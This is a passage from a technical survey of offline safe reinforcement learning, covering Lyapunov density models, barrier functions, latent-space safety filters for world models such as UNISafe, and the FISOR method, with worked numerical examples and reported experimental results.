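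Suppose a recorded pair has an energy of 2, and every route from the next state passes through an energy of 8. With γ = 1, the correct value is 8. If both networks give −3 for an unrecorded action in the next state, the policy chooses that action and the target becomes max{2, −3} = 2, so G no longer reflects the high energy ahead. But the target can't fall below 2, because the maximum includes E. In the worst case, the targets for recorded pairs match those of a plain density model, whereas errors in an ordinary value function have no such limit. Kang and colleagues point out that taking the larger of G and E after training extends this limit to all pairs and never increases the error they analyse.

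They also add the penalty from conservative Q-learning with its sign reversed, so that it raises G instead of lowering it. The term they add to the loss is

−β × ln(sum over actions of e^G(s,a))

with β = 10 for the robot and 1 for the other two tasks. Reversing the sign does not produce an exact mirror image of the original penalty. The upward push on each action is proportional to e^G, so it is strongest where G is already high. If three actions have values of 4, 3 and −2, and the −2 is an underestimate, that action receives only 0.2% of the push. Weighting the actions by e^(−G) would give it 99%. The printed term can still help indirectly if the network generalises the increase to similar actions, but it barely acts on the underestimated action that the policy is most likely to choose.

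In two of the three tasks, Kang and colleagues also assigned points where a run ended early a log-density three standard deviations below the lowest in the dataset, to make training more robust. If the lowest value were −20 and the standard deviation 4, such a point would get a log-density of −32, or an energy of 32. The update passes this energy back to every state-action pair from which such an ending is unavoidable. G then reflects the danger of failure as well as the data density, much like the worst-case value of a constraint function h.

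### Planning with G as a constraint

The trained G constrains a planner that uses a learned dynamics model. At each step, the planner searches for the sequence of H actions with the highest predicted reward, subject to G(s,a) ≤ −ln c at every step of the plan. It carries out the first action and then plans again, which is called model predictive control.

In the experiments, the planner draws 8,000 random candidates in one task and 1,024 in the other two. It discards those that break the constraint and picks the best of the rest. If no candidate passes, the controller takes the action of the policy trained alongside G.

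If G is exact and the first action is permitted, a permitted action exists at every later step, but random sampling may miss it. If 0.1% of the sampled range is permitted, 1,024 independent draws miss it 36% of the time. Errors in a learned G can also rule out every action. In both cases, the controller uses a fallback policy that tries to keep the system near the data, regardless of the task.

All the experiments use H = 1, so the planner evaluates G only in the current state. It observes that state directly, so errors in the dynamics model do not affect the constraint. Only G can account for risks at later steps. The planner also looks just one step ahead when pursuing reward, taking the permitted action whose predicted next state is closest to the target.

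### What discounting does to the density update

The exact LDM uses γ = 1, but most of the error analysis needs γ < 1, which makes the update a contraction. Repeated updates then approach a unique fixed point:

G*(s₀,a₀) = min over later actions of [max over t ≥ 0 of γᵗE(sₜ,aₜ)]

Kang and colleagues say that the discount treats distant densities as lower than they are, which could allow for greater uncertainty about the future. The discount has this effect only where the density is above 1, so that the energy is negative. With γ = 0.99, an energy of 5 that lies 100 steps ahead counts as 1.83, which corresponds to a density of 0.16 instead of 0.0067. A distant departure from the data therefore looks less serious, as a distant crash does in reachability.

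Discounting can also leave the controller with no permitted action. Suppose that the energy is 1 now, that every route reaches a state-action pair with energy 20 after n steps, and that the highest permitted value is 5. With γ = 0.99, the discounted value is 20γⁿ, which is 4.997 for n = 138 and 5.05 for n = 137. The controller may therefore act when that pair is 138 steps away, but one step later it has no permitted action, even though leaving the data was already certain. In general, the discounted update only ensures that some next action has G(s',a') ≤ G(s,a)/γ, so with γ = 0.99 the lowest available value can rise by about 1% per step.

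Where the data are dense, the discount causes a different error. Probability density can exceed 1 for continuous variables. If the system can stay forever at a density of e, or about 2.72, then E = −1 at every step and the correct worst-case value is −1. But −1 does not solve the update equation G = max{−1, γG}. With γ = 0.99, repeated updates starting from −1 give −0.99, −0.98 and so on, approaching the only solution, which is 0. A region where E = −10 forever also gets 0. The discounted model therefore can't distinguish between densities above 1, and no action can meet a threshold above 1.

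Such densities are common when there are many variables. If the robot's 15 state and action variables were independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1, the energy would be about −21 at the centre of the data and about −13 at a typical recorded point. The discounted value would be 0 for nearly every run that can stay near the centre. Measuring the variables in smaller units would make the energies positive and change which pairs the model can tell apart. With γ = 1, changing the units doesn't affect which pairs it can tell apart.

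The discounted safety update of Fisac and colleagues gives the correct value of −1 here, because it averages in the present penalty. El-Hajj and colleagues show that, for reachability problems, multiplying by γᵗ, as the LDM update does, preserves the sign of the value. For an LDM, discounting therefore leaves only the level set for a density of exactly 1 unaffected.

Setting γ = 1 avoids both errors, but values that are too high may then never fall, as happens on a grid that starts above the maximal model. The conservative term adds to this risk because it pushes G up. Kang and colleagues nevertheless used γ = 1 for two of their three tasks and 0.9 for the third.

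### How fitting errors accumulate

For γ < 1, Kang and colleagues compare the learned G after K rounds with the fixed point G* that belongs to the learned energy. They state that the average error over the recorded data is at most

Rε/(1−γ) + γᴷ × ‖E − G*‖

Here ε is the largest average fitting error in any round, and ‖E − G*‖ is the largest initial gap between E and G*. The recoverability R is the largest factor by which the density can grow along any run:

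R = max of P(s_T,a_T)/P(s₀,a₀), over all starting pairs in the data, later actions and times T ≥ 0

If a controller can go from a pair with density 0.01 to one with density 0.1, R is at least 10. It is never below 1, because T can be 0.

The second term of the bound is the initial gap, which is multiplied by γ each round. With γ = 0.99, a gap of 5 falls to 0.03 after 500 rounds. The first term adds up the fitting errors. An error made in one round carries into every later round and is multiplied by γ each time, so the total contains the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). The factor R is meant to account for errors that move between pairs with different densities.

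With R = 10, ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the first term is 10 × 0.01/0.01 = 10. An error of 10 in log-density corresponds to a factor of about 22,000 in density, so a small fitting error makes the bound useless for choosing a threshold.

The proof also needs a different ratio from the one in the definition of R. Errors spread backward from a pair to the pairs that lead to it, so the average error grows most when common pairs lead to a rare one. Suppose state A makes up 99% of the data and always leads to B, where the system stays, and B makes up the other 1%. The density never rises along a run, so R = 1. If every round overestimates G at B by 1 and fits A exactly, then ε = 0.01, and with γ = 0.99 the bound approaches 1. But the estimate at B rises toward 100, because 0.99 × 100 + 1 = 100, and the estimate at A rises toward 99. The correct value is about 4.6 at both, so the average error approaches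 94.

Kang and colleagues describe a one-step version of R as measuring how far the density can decrease, so they may have intended the inverse ratio. A coefficient like the one in Kumar and colleagues' bound would repair the proof. It is the largest factor by which a state-action pair's frequency in runs that start from the data can exceed its frequency in the data. In the example, this coefficient is 100, which raises the bound to 100. In offline learning, it is infinite if the minimum over actions can select a pair with zero density. The fitting error ε gives no weight to such pairs, so the analysis does not cover underestimates for actions outside the data.

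### The guarantee for a whole run

Kang and colleagues turn the average error into a guarantee about density along a run. If the density model is exact, training has run for many rounds and the first action satisfies G(s₀,a₀) ≤ −ln c, then for any later time t some sequence of actions gives

ln P(sₜ,aₜ) ≥ γ^(−t) × [ln c − Rε/(c(1−γ))]

The factor γ^(−t) comes from the discount. If γᵗE(sₜ,aₜ) is at most 5, then E(sₜ,aₜ) can be as large as 5/γᵗ. Even with no fitting error, a lower bound of −5 on the log-density therefore becomes about −13.7 after 100 steps at γ = 0.99. The bound on the density falls from 0.0067 to about one in a million.

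Dividing by c is necessary because the earlier bound covers only the average error, which could come entirely from a single pair. If that pair has density c, its error can be 1/c times the average. With the earlier figures and c = 0.0067, the error term is already about 1,480 at the first step, so the guarantee is useless in practice. This calculation uses R without correction, and the corrected coefficient would usually be larger.

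With γ = 1, the factor γ^(−t) disappears. A number of steps then replaces 1/(1−γ) in the first term, provided that after that many steps the system always reaches states where E and G nearly agree. Kang and colleagues suggest that stable systems may meet this condition. If it takes 50 steps, the bound on the average error is 10 × 50 × 0.01 = 5, half the earlier bound, but dividing by c still gives about 740.

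For a planner that uses only a density limit, the paper proves a bound that covers only the H steps of the plan and requires extra smoothness assumptions. In the corridor example, moving right leads to a state where every recorded action is rare. A learned LDM still prevents that move if the density model is accurate and the threshold is at least R(H+2)ε plus the density of the rare actions. With H = 10 and 100 rare actions, R is 100 and the threshold cannot exceed 1/22, so the average fitting error ε must be below about 0.00004.

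Another result bounds the difference between the planner's predicted and actual reward. It assumes that the model's error is at most proportional to 1/√P, so predictions are better where the data are denser. Even if G is trained perfectly, the bound for a run of T steps includes the term T × ln(1/c), which is about 500 when T = 100 and c = 0.0067.

These bounds show which errors matter and why the discount is a drawback, but they are too loose to certify a real controller, so the case for a learned LDM depends mainly on the experiments.

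### Random next states

The definition of G assumes that each state and action leads to a single next state. Five of the seven model-free reachability methods that Ganai and colleagues classify make the same assumption. If the next state is partly random, training with a squared error fits G to the average of the targets, which can hide a chance of failure, as it can in reachability. For example, if a familiar action leads to a pair with G = 1 nine times in ten and a pair with G = 10 otherwise, the average is 1.9, below the limit of 2.303 for c = 0.1.

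The update does not even give the correct average of the worst energy. Veviurko, Böhmer and de Weerdt (2024), in *To the Max*, give an example with rewards that also works with energies. A run begins with an energy of 6, and its later energy is either 12 or 0 with equal probability. The worst energy is therefore 12 or 6, which averages 9. But if the update averages the later energies before comparing them with the first, it gives max{6, 6} = 6.

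Under a second policy, the run also begins with an energy of 6, but the later energy is 9 or 7. This policy's value is 8, which is correct. A controller that minimises G chooses the first policy because its value is only 6, although its average worst energy is higher than the second policy's. For a fixed policy, Jensen's inequality ensures that the value is never too high, so randomness adds to the underestimation that makes learned LDMs unsafe.

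Veviurko and colleagues correct this by giving the value function the largest reward so far as an extra input. Nägele, Olle and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning*, also add this maximum to the state, and give a reward equal to any increase in it. If the original rewards are 3, 5 and 4, the new ones are 3, 2 and 0, which add up to the maximum of 5. Standard reinforcement learning can then maximise the sum.

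The extra input is necessary because the best action can depend on what has already happened. In a two-step example by Nägele and colleagues, which maximises the expected minimum of the rewards, the best second action depends on whether the first reward was 1 or −1. With distribution shift, this dependence would have the odd effect that a controller that has already met an energy of 8 has no reason to avoid another 8, because the maximum stays the same.

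Learning the probability of ever leaving the data avoids this problem. *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) does the same for safety rules, learning the probability of ever breaking one from a penalty that is either 1 or 0. Because max{1, p} = 1 and max{0, p} = p for any probability p, averaging before or after taking the maximum gives the same result. But each density threshold would need its own function.

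In *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022) learn a distribution of worst-case values and require a chosen quantile to be at most zero. In the example with values of 1 and 10, the average is 1.9 but the 95% quantile is 10, so a limit on that quantile would reject the action. They approximate the distribution with a bell curve, which would fit two separate outcomes like these poorly.

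Kang and colleagues analyse the case in which observations reveal only part of the state, which is similar to random dynamics, though they do not treat random dynamics directly. The same observation and action can then have different outcomes, and the update averages over them. Their error bound includes an extra term for the difference between the averaged update and the exact one. The guarantee applies to a simplified system that always moves to the average next observation, which may never occur. For example, if a robot passes an obstacle on the left half the time and on the right otherwise, its average position is inside the obstacle.

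### Hopper, lunar lander and SimGlucose

Kang and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. In hopper, a one-legged robot has to reach a given position without falling. In lunar lander, a spacecraft has to land on a given pad. In SimGlucose, a controller gives insulin to keep a patient's blood glucose near 140.

| | Hopper | Lunar lander | SimGlucose |
|---|---|---|---|
| State variables | 12 | 8 | 2 |
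| Action variables | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Recorded transitions | 8,499,511 | 1,650,022 | 1 million |
| Source of the data | Noisy experts moving to random positions | Noisy experts landing at random positions | A simple feedback controller aiming for 140 |
| Discount factor for G | 1 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Tests of each method | 10 for each of 5 targets | 10 for each of 2 pads | 100 |

The tests compared the LDM with three alternatives, all using the same type of planner. The first limited the energy E of each action, the second limited the disagreement among five dynamics models, and the third had no constraint. The first two also had fallback policies, each trained to choose the actions that best satisfied its planner's constraint. Each method ran with five random seeds.

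The threshold had a large effect on the results. Kang and colleagues expressed it as the percentage of recorded pairs that it ruled out, to compare different types of constraint. In hopper, the robot fell over at 0%, hopped to its target at 50% and stood still at 100%. At 0%, the planner exploited errors in the dynamics model. At 100%, the threshold excluded all recorded pairs, so the robot's behaviour probably came mostly from the fallback policy.

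The comparison measured each method's average reward at its best threshold and the sum of its average rewards over a range of thresholds. Kang and colleagues report that the LDM planner performed best in all three tasks. The density and ensemble planners did better than the unconstrained one, which rarely succeeded. The scores appear only in plots, as medians with the 25th to 75th percentile range.

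Another test on lunar lander compared discount factors γ of 1, 0.99, 0.95 and 0.9 for G, with three seeds each and the density planner for comparison. This is the only direct test of the discount factor, and its results also appear only as curves. Kang and colleagues do not discuss them in the text, so the test gives little guidance on how to choose γ.

With a planning horizon of H = 1, the density planner checks only the present action, so the comparison tests the LDM where its advantage should be largest. The corridor example proves that the density planner can also fail with a longer horizon, but the experiments do not measure how often this happens in practice. They also omit *MOPO* and *MOReL*, whose value functions include penalties from later steps of a simulated run. In SimGlucose, the recorded controller aims for the same glucose level as the task, so a policy that copies it would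 have been a natural comparison.

Relabelling the early endings in hopper and lunar lander may also have favoured the LDM. Kang and colleagues describe the relabelling as part of LDM training, while the density planner used the flow's own estimates. If so, only the LDM received explicit information about which states count as failures, and part of its advantage may come from that information rather than from looking ahead. The SimGlucose result does not have this problem, but its two state variables, current glucose and calorie intake, do not record earlier insulin doses, so the state and action may not determine the next reading.

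Kang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether a run stayed within the data, so they used the failure rate. They reasoned that the recorded points are concentrated in states where the system has not failed. But a robot can move in an unfamiliar way without falling, and it can fall from a familiar state because its model is inaccurate. In the two relabelled tasks, the failure rate also partly matches the training labels, because the LDM was trained to treat failures as unfamiliar.

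Comparing each method at its best threshold is fair, but finding that threshold requires trying many in the simulator. An offline learner would have to choose one before deployment, and in medicine it could not test settings that let a patient's glucose fall dangerously low. The sum over thresholds shows how sensitive a method is to this choice, although it depends on the range of thresholds included. The experiments support using an LDM instead of a one-step density limit when the planner uses a short horizon and the threshold can be tuned, but they do not show that the LDM's guarantee holds for a learned model.

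## Treating unfamiliar states as failures: barrier functions and world models (2023 to 2026)

Kang and colleagues tested the Lyapunov density model (LDM) on systems with at most 15 state and action variables. A robot that relies on cameras can't be described by such a short list. Since 2023, several groups have addressed this problem with safety filters, programs that let any controller run and override an action only when it would make a failure hard or impossible to avoid. These groups count going outside the training data as a failure, either instead of a collision or in addition to it.

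### In-distribution barrier functions

Engineers often build safety filters from a barrier function B(s), which is at least zero in a safe set and negative outside it. In continuous time, the filter permits an action only if

rate of change of B ≥ −kB(s)

for some constant k > 0. B can then shrink no faster than exponentially, so it may approach zero but never falls below it. Suppose a robot moves at whatever velocity the controller commands, B is its distance from a wall in metres, and k is 1 per second. At 2 metres the robot may approach the wall at up to 2 metres per second, and at half a metre at only half a metre per second. The filter picks the permitted action closest to the one the controller proposed.

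Castañeda and colleagues learn such a function from demonstrations that contain no failures and no states from which failure is unavoidable. The training also needs examples of unfamiliar states, which the log lacks by definition, so they generate them:

1. Train a network to predict how likely each action is in a recorded state.
2. Draw random actions in recorded states and keep those with a probability density below a threshold.
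3. Use a learned model of the dynamics to predict where each of these actions leads after one time step, and label the result unsafe.

Training then penalizes the network for B when B is too low in a recorded state, when B is too high in a generated state, and when a recorded action violates the barrier condition. The third penalty keeps the filter from being too strict, because it pushes B to permit every recorded action.

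The labels from step 3 can be wrong, since an unusual action may lead to a familiar state. In the earlier system s' = 2s + a with the behaviour policy a = −1.5s, the action −2 is unusual at s = 1 but leads directly to 0, the centre of the data. Training would then push B both up and down at 0.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter on two simulated tasks with camera images. An encoder network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, called the latent state. In the first task, a controller steered a robot straight toward a goal, even if an obstacle was in the way. In the second, a controller drove a car straight ahead in a corridor with four right-angled turns. The table gives the share of time spent in collision or, in the first task, outside the room. For the two alternative filters, it gives the result at the best of three thresholds.

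| Filter | Robot navigation | Driving |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.7% | 81.0% |
| In-distribution barrier function | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| Limit on action density | 2.5% | 8.8% |
| Limit on ensemble disagreement | 42.9% | 78.6% |

The density filter came closest, but it changed the controller's actions much more, by a total of 751 in the driving task compared with 278. It was also handicapped because it let the original action through if none of 200 random actions met its threshold.

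The comparison did not include an LDM. Castañeda and colleagues avoided the min-max update, so their training does not bootstrap from its own estimates. But it enforces the barrier condition only at sampled points, and they state that the system is not guaranteed to stay within the data. The boundary is also fixed once training ends, whereas an LDM gives a level set for every density threshold.

### Reachability inside a world model

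A world model combines an encoder with a transition model, which predicts the next latent state z' from the present one, z, and an action. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, use one to prevent failures that are hard to express as a formula, such as spilling sweets from an open bag. They label recorded images as failures or not, and a classifier learns a constraint function h(z) from the labels. The discounted min-max update of 2019 then gives the worst-case value. In the present notation, which reverses their signs, it is

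V(z) ← (1−γ)h(z) + γ max{h(z), min over a of [average V(z')]}

The average allows for transition models with random predictions, but it can hide a small chance of failure, as in the earlier examples with random dynamics.

Training the filter requires no further interaction with the real system. Each simulated run starts from a recorded observation and, in one experiment, stops after 25 steps so that it does not drift too far from the data. At deployment, the filter predicts the next latent state z' under the proposed action. If V(z') is below −δ, where δ is a small safety margin, the robot carries out the action. Otherwise a fallback policy takes over and acts to minimize V.

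In simulation, a car had to steer around an obstacle from 250 starting states where an exact controller could avoid a collision. The image-based fallback policy succeeded from 240 of them, compared with 246 for a policy that knew the car's true position. On a real robot arm, a policy that lifted an open bag of Skittles by the wrong end spilled some in 11 of 15 runs. With the filter, it spilled some in 4 of 15 runs, and in three of those it spilled only one.

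The filter still worked when the Skittles bag was a different colour, but it failed to prevent spills from two kinds of M&M's bags, which are stiffer. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that the encoder handled the new appearance but the transition model could not predict how the new bags would move. They acknowledge that the filter protects only against outcomes the world model can predict, so the log has to contain some failures.

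*Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) shows how a safety filter can fail when its world model simulates states missing from the data. In one example, a car must avoid two regions, but the logged data contain no examples of it entering one of them. When the world model simulates the car driving into that region, the predicted car jumps to a safe position outside it. The classifier correctly rates that position as safe, so V is negative and the filter lets the real car drive into the forbidden region. Taking the minimum over actions favours such errors, so this is extrapolation error again, now caused by the transition model.

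### Adding uncertain predictions to the failure set

The remedy of Seo and colleagues, called UNISafe, counts a prediction as a failure if it is too uncertain. Training has six steps:

1. Train the world model and the failure classifier on the log, then freeze the world model.
2. Train several smaller networks on the same transitions. Each predicts the next latent state as a bell curve with its own mean and spread.
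3. Define the uncertainty u(z,a) as the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual ones. Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is, and this difference is called the Jensen–Rényi divergence.
4. Choose a threshold ε using recorded runs that were not part of the training data.
5. Replace h with max{h(z), κ(u − ε)}, where κ is a positive constant. This is positive if the classifier detects a failure or if the transition into the state was too uncertain.
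6. Learn V and the fallback policy in simulated runs, using the min-max update with the new penalty.

At deployment, the fallback policy takes over if the proposed action has an uncertainty above ε or leads to a state where V is too high. If the fallback action is too uncertain, the robot can stop and wait for help.

The uncertainty measure u separates missing knowledge from randomness. If two networks predict a single number with means 4 apart and standard deviations of 1, their predictions hardly overlap and u is 0.675, close to its maximum of ln 2 (0.693). With standard deviations of 10, the predictions overlap almost completely and u is 0.02. The variance of the two means is 4 in both cases, so a filter based on that variance would also reject actions whose outcomes are merely noisy.

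The threshold ε is calculated from unused runs. For each run, the filter's designer finds the level that 95% of its transitions stay below. With 100 runs, ε is the 96th smallest of these levels. A new run from the same source then has at least a 95% chance of having 95% or more of its transitions below ε. Even so, 100 steps through familiar states may include five false alarms. The guarantee also does not cover how many unfamiliar transitions the filter detects, since there are no examples of them to calibrate on. In a car experiment whose log contained no failures, the filter classified 5% of unsafe states as safe, and raising ε by 0.3 increased this to 56%.

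The main simulated test asked a robot arm to pull out the middle block of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The filters supervised the same policy from 1,000 random starting positions:

| What the filter counts as failure | Succeeded | Failed | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Unfamiliar transitions only | 71% | 28% | 1% |
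| Known failures and low density | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| Known failures and high variance of the means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| Known failures and high u | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The variance-based filter failed slightly less often than the one based on u, but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished. The filter in the third row is the closest available test of the idea behind LDMs and in-distribution barrier functions. It learned only from successful runs, so it had to treat every failure as unfamiliar. It did little better than the filter for known failures, which suggests that labelled failures are worth using when the log has them. However, it also learned from half as many runs and used neither of the earlier training methods.

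Seo and colleagues also trained a policy whose reward included a penalty for uncertainty, as in *MOPO*. The policy failed in 63% of runs on its own and in 26% under UNISafe's supervision, although a third of the supervised runs were left unfinished. They tried only one penalty weight, but the result fits the earlier objection that a policy can still enter uncertain states when the reward outweighs the penalty.

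In the hardware test, a robot arm played Jenga using a world model trained on 720 runs, 90 of them failures. Seo and colleagues replayed the actions from 50 runs in which the tower had collapsed. The tower collapsed again in 82% of the replays with the filter for known failures and in 8% with UNISafe. Replayed actions do not adapt to the filter's corrections, so the test shows that UNISafe can prevent a collapse but not that the robot can then complete its move.

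The benefit depends on which data the log lacks. In another car experiment, the log contained 1,000 expert runs that avoided the obstacle and a varying number of random runs, some of which hit it. With 50 random runs, UNISafe classified 5% of unsafe states as safe, compared with 30% for the filter for known failures. With 500 random runs, the two filters were equally accurate.

### Density and disagreement as measures of model error

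LDMs use low data density as a sign that predictions may be wrong, and UNISafe uses disagreement between networks. Neither measures the error itself.

Density becomes harder to interpret as the number of variables grows. For n independent, normally distributed variables, the log-density at the centre is about n/2 higher than at a typical data point. The difference was about 7.5 in the earlier example with 15 variables, but it is 768 with 1,536, the size of UNISafe's latent state for robot arms. A threshold low enough to admit typical recorded points also admits the centre, even though no recorded point is near it. High density can be just as misleading in real latent states, although their variables are not independent and normally distributed.

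Seo and colleagues attribute the density filter's weaker results to the difficulty of estimating densities in large latent spaces. In the car experiment without recorded failures, the filter classified 44% of unsafe states as safe when its density model used latent states alone. Including the action, as LDMs do, reduced this to 12%, compared with 5% for ensemble disagreement. The action matters because the transition model often maps an unfamiliar action to a familiar-looking next state.

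Castañeda and colleagues found the opposite ranking, with density performing far better than disagreement. But their density filter used the simulator's true state, which has only a few variables, while their ensemble used latent states. The two results are compatible if density works well for small state descriptions but poorly for large latent states.

Thin data coverage does cause many prediction errors. Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, trained a world model on video from 200 simulated tasks and tested it on ten new ones. Its predictions there were much worse than repeating the last image. After further training on 50 runs per task, they were better than repeating it, even when the runs consisted of random actions. Hansen and Wang also tested three warning signals, including how much predictions vary when the model's random noise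 changes. Across 9,000 recorded sequences, each signal's correlation with prediction quality was about 0.8 in absolute value, and all three predicted quality better than the number of images recorded for a task did. That number is a crude measure of coverage, so the result is little evidence of how the signals would compare with a good density model.

Those simulations used the same physical rules for training and testing. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) trained a world model of a car on 1,500 runs and then changed the rules by adding a slippery zone that made the car move 1.5 times as fast. The ensemble's disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside and stayed below UNISafe's threshold until the car crashed. A density model of the log could not have revealed the change either, because the log covered the same positions and steering actions.

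Disagreement can also miss errors when the physical rules stay the same. In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) tested a widely used type of world model on four simulated tasks and observed that long predicted runs tend to drift back to well-covered latent states even when the real system goes elsewhere. Disagreement then falls while the prediction remains wrong. Disagreement still reliably identified individual unfamiliar transitions, which helps UNISafe because its worst-case value records them. But if the first wrong transition stays just below the threshold, the states that follow may all look familiar and go unflagged. Berger and colleagues describe the drift as an observation rather than a definitive finding because they identified it from plots.

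Too much disagreement can also keep a robot from finishing its task. In a test by Cao and Bansal, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. UNISafe had the fewest failures under added model errors, but it often left the task unfinished because disagreement kept crossing the threshold and the fallback policy kept interrupting until the arm stalled.

Their own filter measures the error directly, by comparing each predicted latent state with the one the encoder infers from the next image. It then uses the worst V within a radius of the next prediction, where the radius is a quantile of past errors, up to a fixed maximum. To keep the share of errors larger than the radius near one in five, the filter raises the quantile by 4 percentage points after each error that exceeds the radius and lowers it by 1 point otherwise.

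Cao and Bansal tested this on a real robot arm that had to throw a tomato from a dustpan into a bin, with 480 replayed runs across all methods and conditions. When the world model received outdated images, their filter rescued twice as many failing runs as the best competing filter. The method starts with the largest radius, but after that it becomes more cautious only once a prediction has been wrong, so it may respond too late if the first large error is the dangerous one.

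### How many safe actions a filter must refuse

A stricter threshold makes any of these filters safer, but it also blocks more safe actions. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian measured this effect in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (November 2026). They used hazardous actions kept out of training to set each filter's threshold so that the filter would accept a new hazardous action with a probability of at most 2%. This method works with any latent state and any classifier, though a poor classifier usually blocks more safe actions.

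The filter refuses some safe actions because of the encoder. If the encoder gives a safe and a dangerous situation the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike. To measure this from a log, Mootz and colleagues group similar latent states and actions into cells. The overlap is the share of safe transitions in cells that also contain a hazardous one. Suppose one cell has 40 safe transitions and no hazardous ones, another has 50 safe and 1 hazardous, and a third has 10 safe and 20 hazardous. A filter that makes one decision per cell and accepts no recorded hazard must refuse the second and third cells, which contain 60 of the 100 safe transitions. The overlap, here 60%, is the smallest share of safe transitions that such a filter can refuse.

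They compared three encoders in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a maze. A block appears at a random place in the maze and is visible only in the camera image. The first encoder came from a world model trained without safety labels, and the second came from a world model that also learned to predict those labels. The third was a separate network trained only on safety labels. "Block hazards" are actions that are dangerous only because of the block. The last column covers runs in which the block did not cut off the goal.

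| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions refused | Block hazards accepted | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World model | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| World model with safety labels | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the planner also reached 72% of the goals, but many of its runs ended in a collision.

The filters in the table refused far fewer safe actions than the overlap would suggest, so the overlap is not a lower limit for them. Their classifiers use the latent state itself and can separate safe from hazardous transitions within a cell. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells. For the separate encoder, it was 52–54% with half as many groups of latent states and 37% with twice as many.

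A classifier of the same design that received the full state, including the block's position, still refused 26% of safe actions, so some refusals have causes other than information lost by the encoder. This refusal rate was higher than with the separate encoder, whose training had already organised the latent state around the safety decision.

Mootz and colleagues also tested whether the latent state preserved the block's position. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in that position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and hazardous in the other. The first world model gave both scenes in every pair almost identical latent states, and its filter made the same decision for both. Uncertainty computed from the latent state and the action would also be nearly the same, so adding unfamiliar transitions to the failure set would not help.

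The 2% limit applies to hazards like those used to set the threshold, which came from random actions. A planner chooses actions differently, so the guarantee may not hold for the hazards it encounters. Mootz and colleagues leave extending the guarantee to those hazards, and testing the method on other world models and real robots, to future work.

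## Feasible regions learned from recorded data (2024 to 2026)

When a log contains accidents as well as successes, an offline learner can estimate physical danger directly instead of treating every unfamiliar state as a failure. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced FISOR, which does this. Earlier offline methods limited the expected total of safety violations, whereas FISOR aims for none. It uses only recorded transitions, without a world model or simulated runs, to learn the feasible region, which is the set of states from which a controller can obey the safety rule forever.

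### A minimum over recorded actions

FISOR starts from the discounted safety update of 2019. For each recorded transition, that update uses the lowest danger estimate Qₕ(s',a') over all actions a' in the next state s'. Offline, extrapolation error tends to make this minimum too low.

Suppose the log contains three actions in state s', equally often, with danger estimates of 0.5, 2 and 3.5. All three estimates are positive, so each action leads to a violation. A fourth action never appears in the log, and the network estimates its danger at −4 although the true value is 6. The minimum over the four actions is −4, so s' looks safe. If h = −1 in the preceding state and γ = 0.99, that state gets a value of −1, the safest possible.

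Restricting the minimum to actions that the behaviour policy takes would solve this, but it requires a model of that policy. Zheng and colleagues avoid the model by using reversed expectile regression, a lopsided squared-error fit that approximates a minimum. They adapted it from implicit Q-learning, which approximates a maximum of reward values in the same way. A second network, Vₕ(s), learns the near-minimum by minimising

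average of w × (Qₕ(s,a) − Vₕ(s))²

The weight w is 1 − τ if Qₕ(s,a) is above Vₕ(s), and τ otherwise. FISOR uses τ = 0.9, so estimates below Vₕ count nine times as much as those above it. The danger estimates themselves minimise

average of [(1−γ)h(s) + γ max{h(s), Vₕ(s')} − Qₕ(s,a)]²

Both averages cover only recorded states and actions, so the fourth action never enters the calculation. For the three recorded ones, the best fit is

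Vₕ(s') = (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 2 + 0.1 × 3.5) / (0.9 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.91

This is close to the recorded minimum of 0.5 and far below the plain average of 2. The preceding state now gets 0.89, which correctly marks it as dangerous. With τ = 0.99, the fit would be 0.54.

The fit lies above the recorded minimum whenever the estimates differ, so a safe state can count as infeasible. For example, if the first action had a value of −0.2 instead of 0.5, Vₕ would be 0.34, and the state would count as infeasible even though one recorded action is safe.

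How often this happens depends on the scale of h. The benchmark logs contain only costs, so Zheng and colleagues set h to −1 where the cost is zero and to 25 elsewhere. They chose 25 because the method worked best when the average of Vₕ was near zero, and they could check that average without running the policy. When some recorded actions in a state are safe forever and the rest cause an immediate violation, the state counts as feasible under an exact fit only if safe actions make up at least 73% of the records. If h were 1 instead of 25 at violations, 10% would be enough.

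With γ = 0.99, the high penalty also increases how far away a violation that is certain to occur must be before discounting hides it, from 69 steps to 325. Both effects shrink the learned feasible region.

### Seeking reward or reducing danger

FISOR's training objective for the policy depends on the state. Where Vₕ(s) ≤ 0, the policy maximises reward using only actions with Qₕ(s,a) ≤ 0. Where Vₕ(s) > 0, a violation is unavoidable, so the objective drops reward and minimises the worst violation. In both cases, a limit on the KL divergence keeps the policy near the behaviour policy β.

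This problem has an exact solution, a weighted copy of the behaviour policy:

π(a|s) is proportional to β(a|s) × w(s,a)

- In a feasible state, w = exp(3Aᵣ) if Qₕ(s,a) ≤ 0, and w = 0 otherwise.
- In an infeasible state, w = exp(−5Aₕ).

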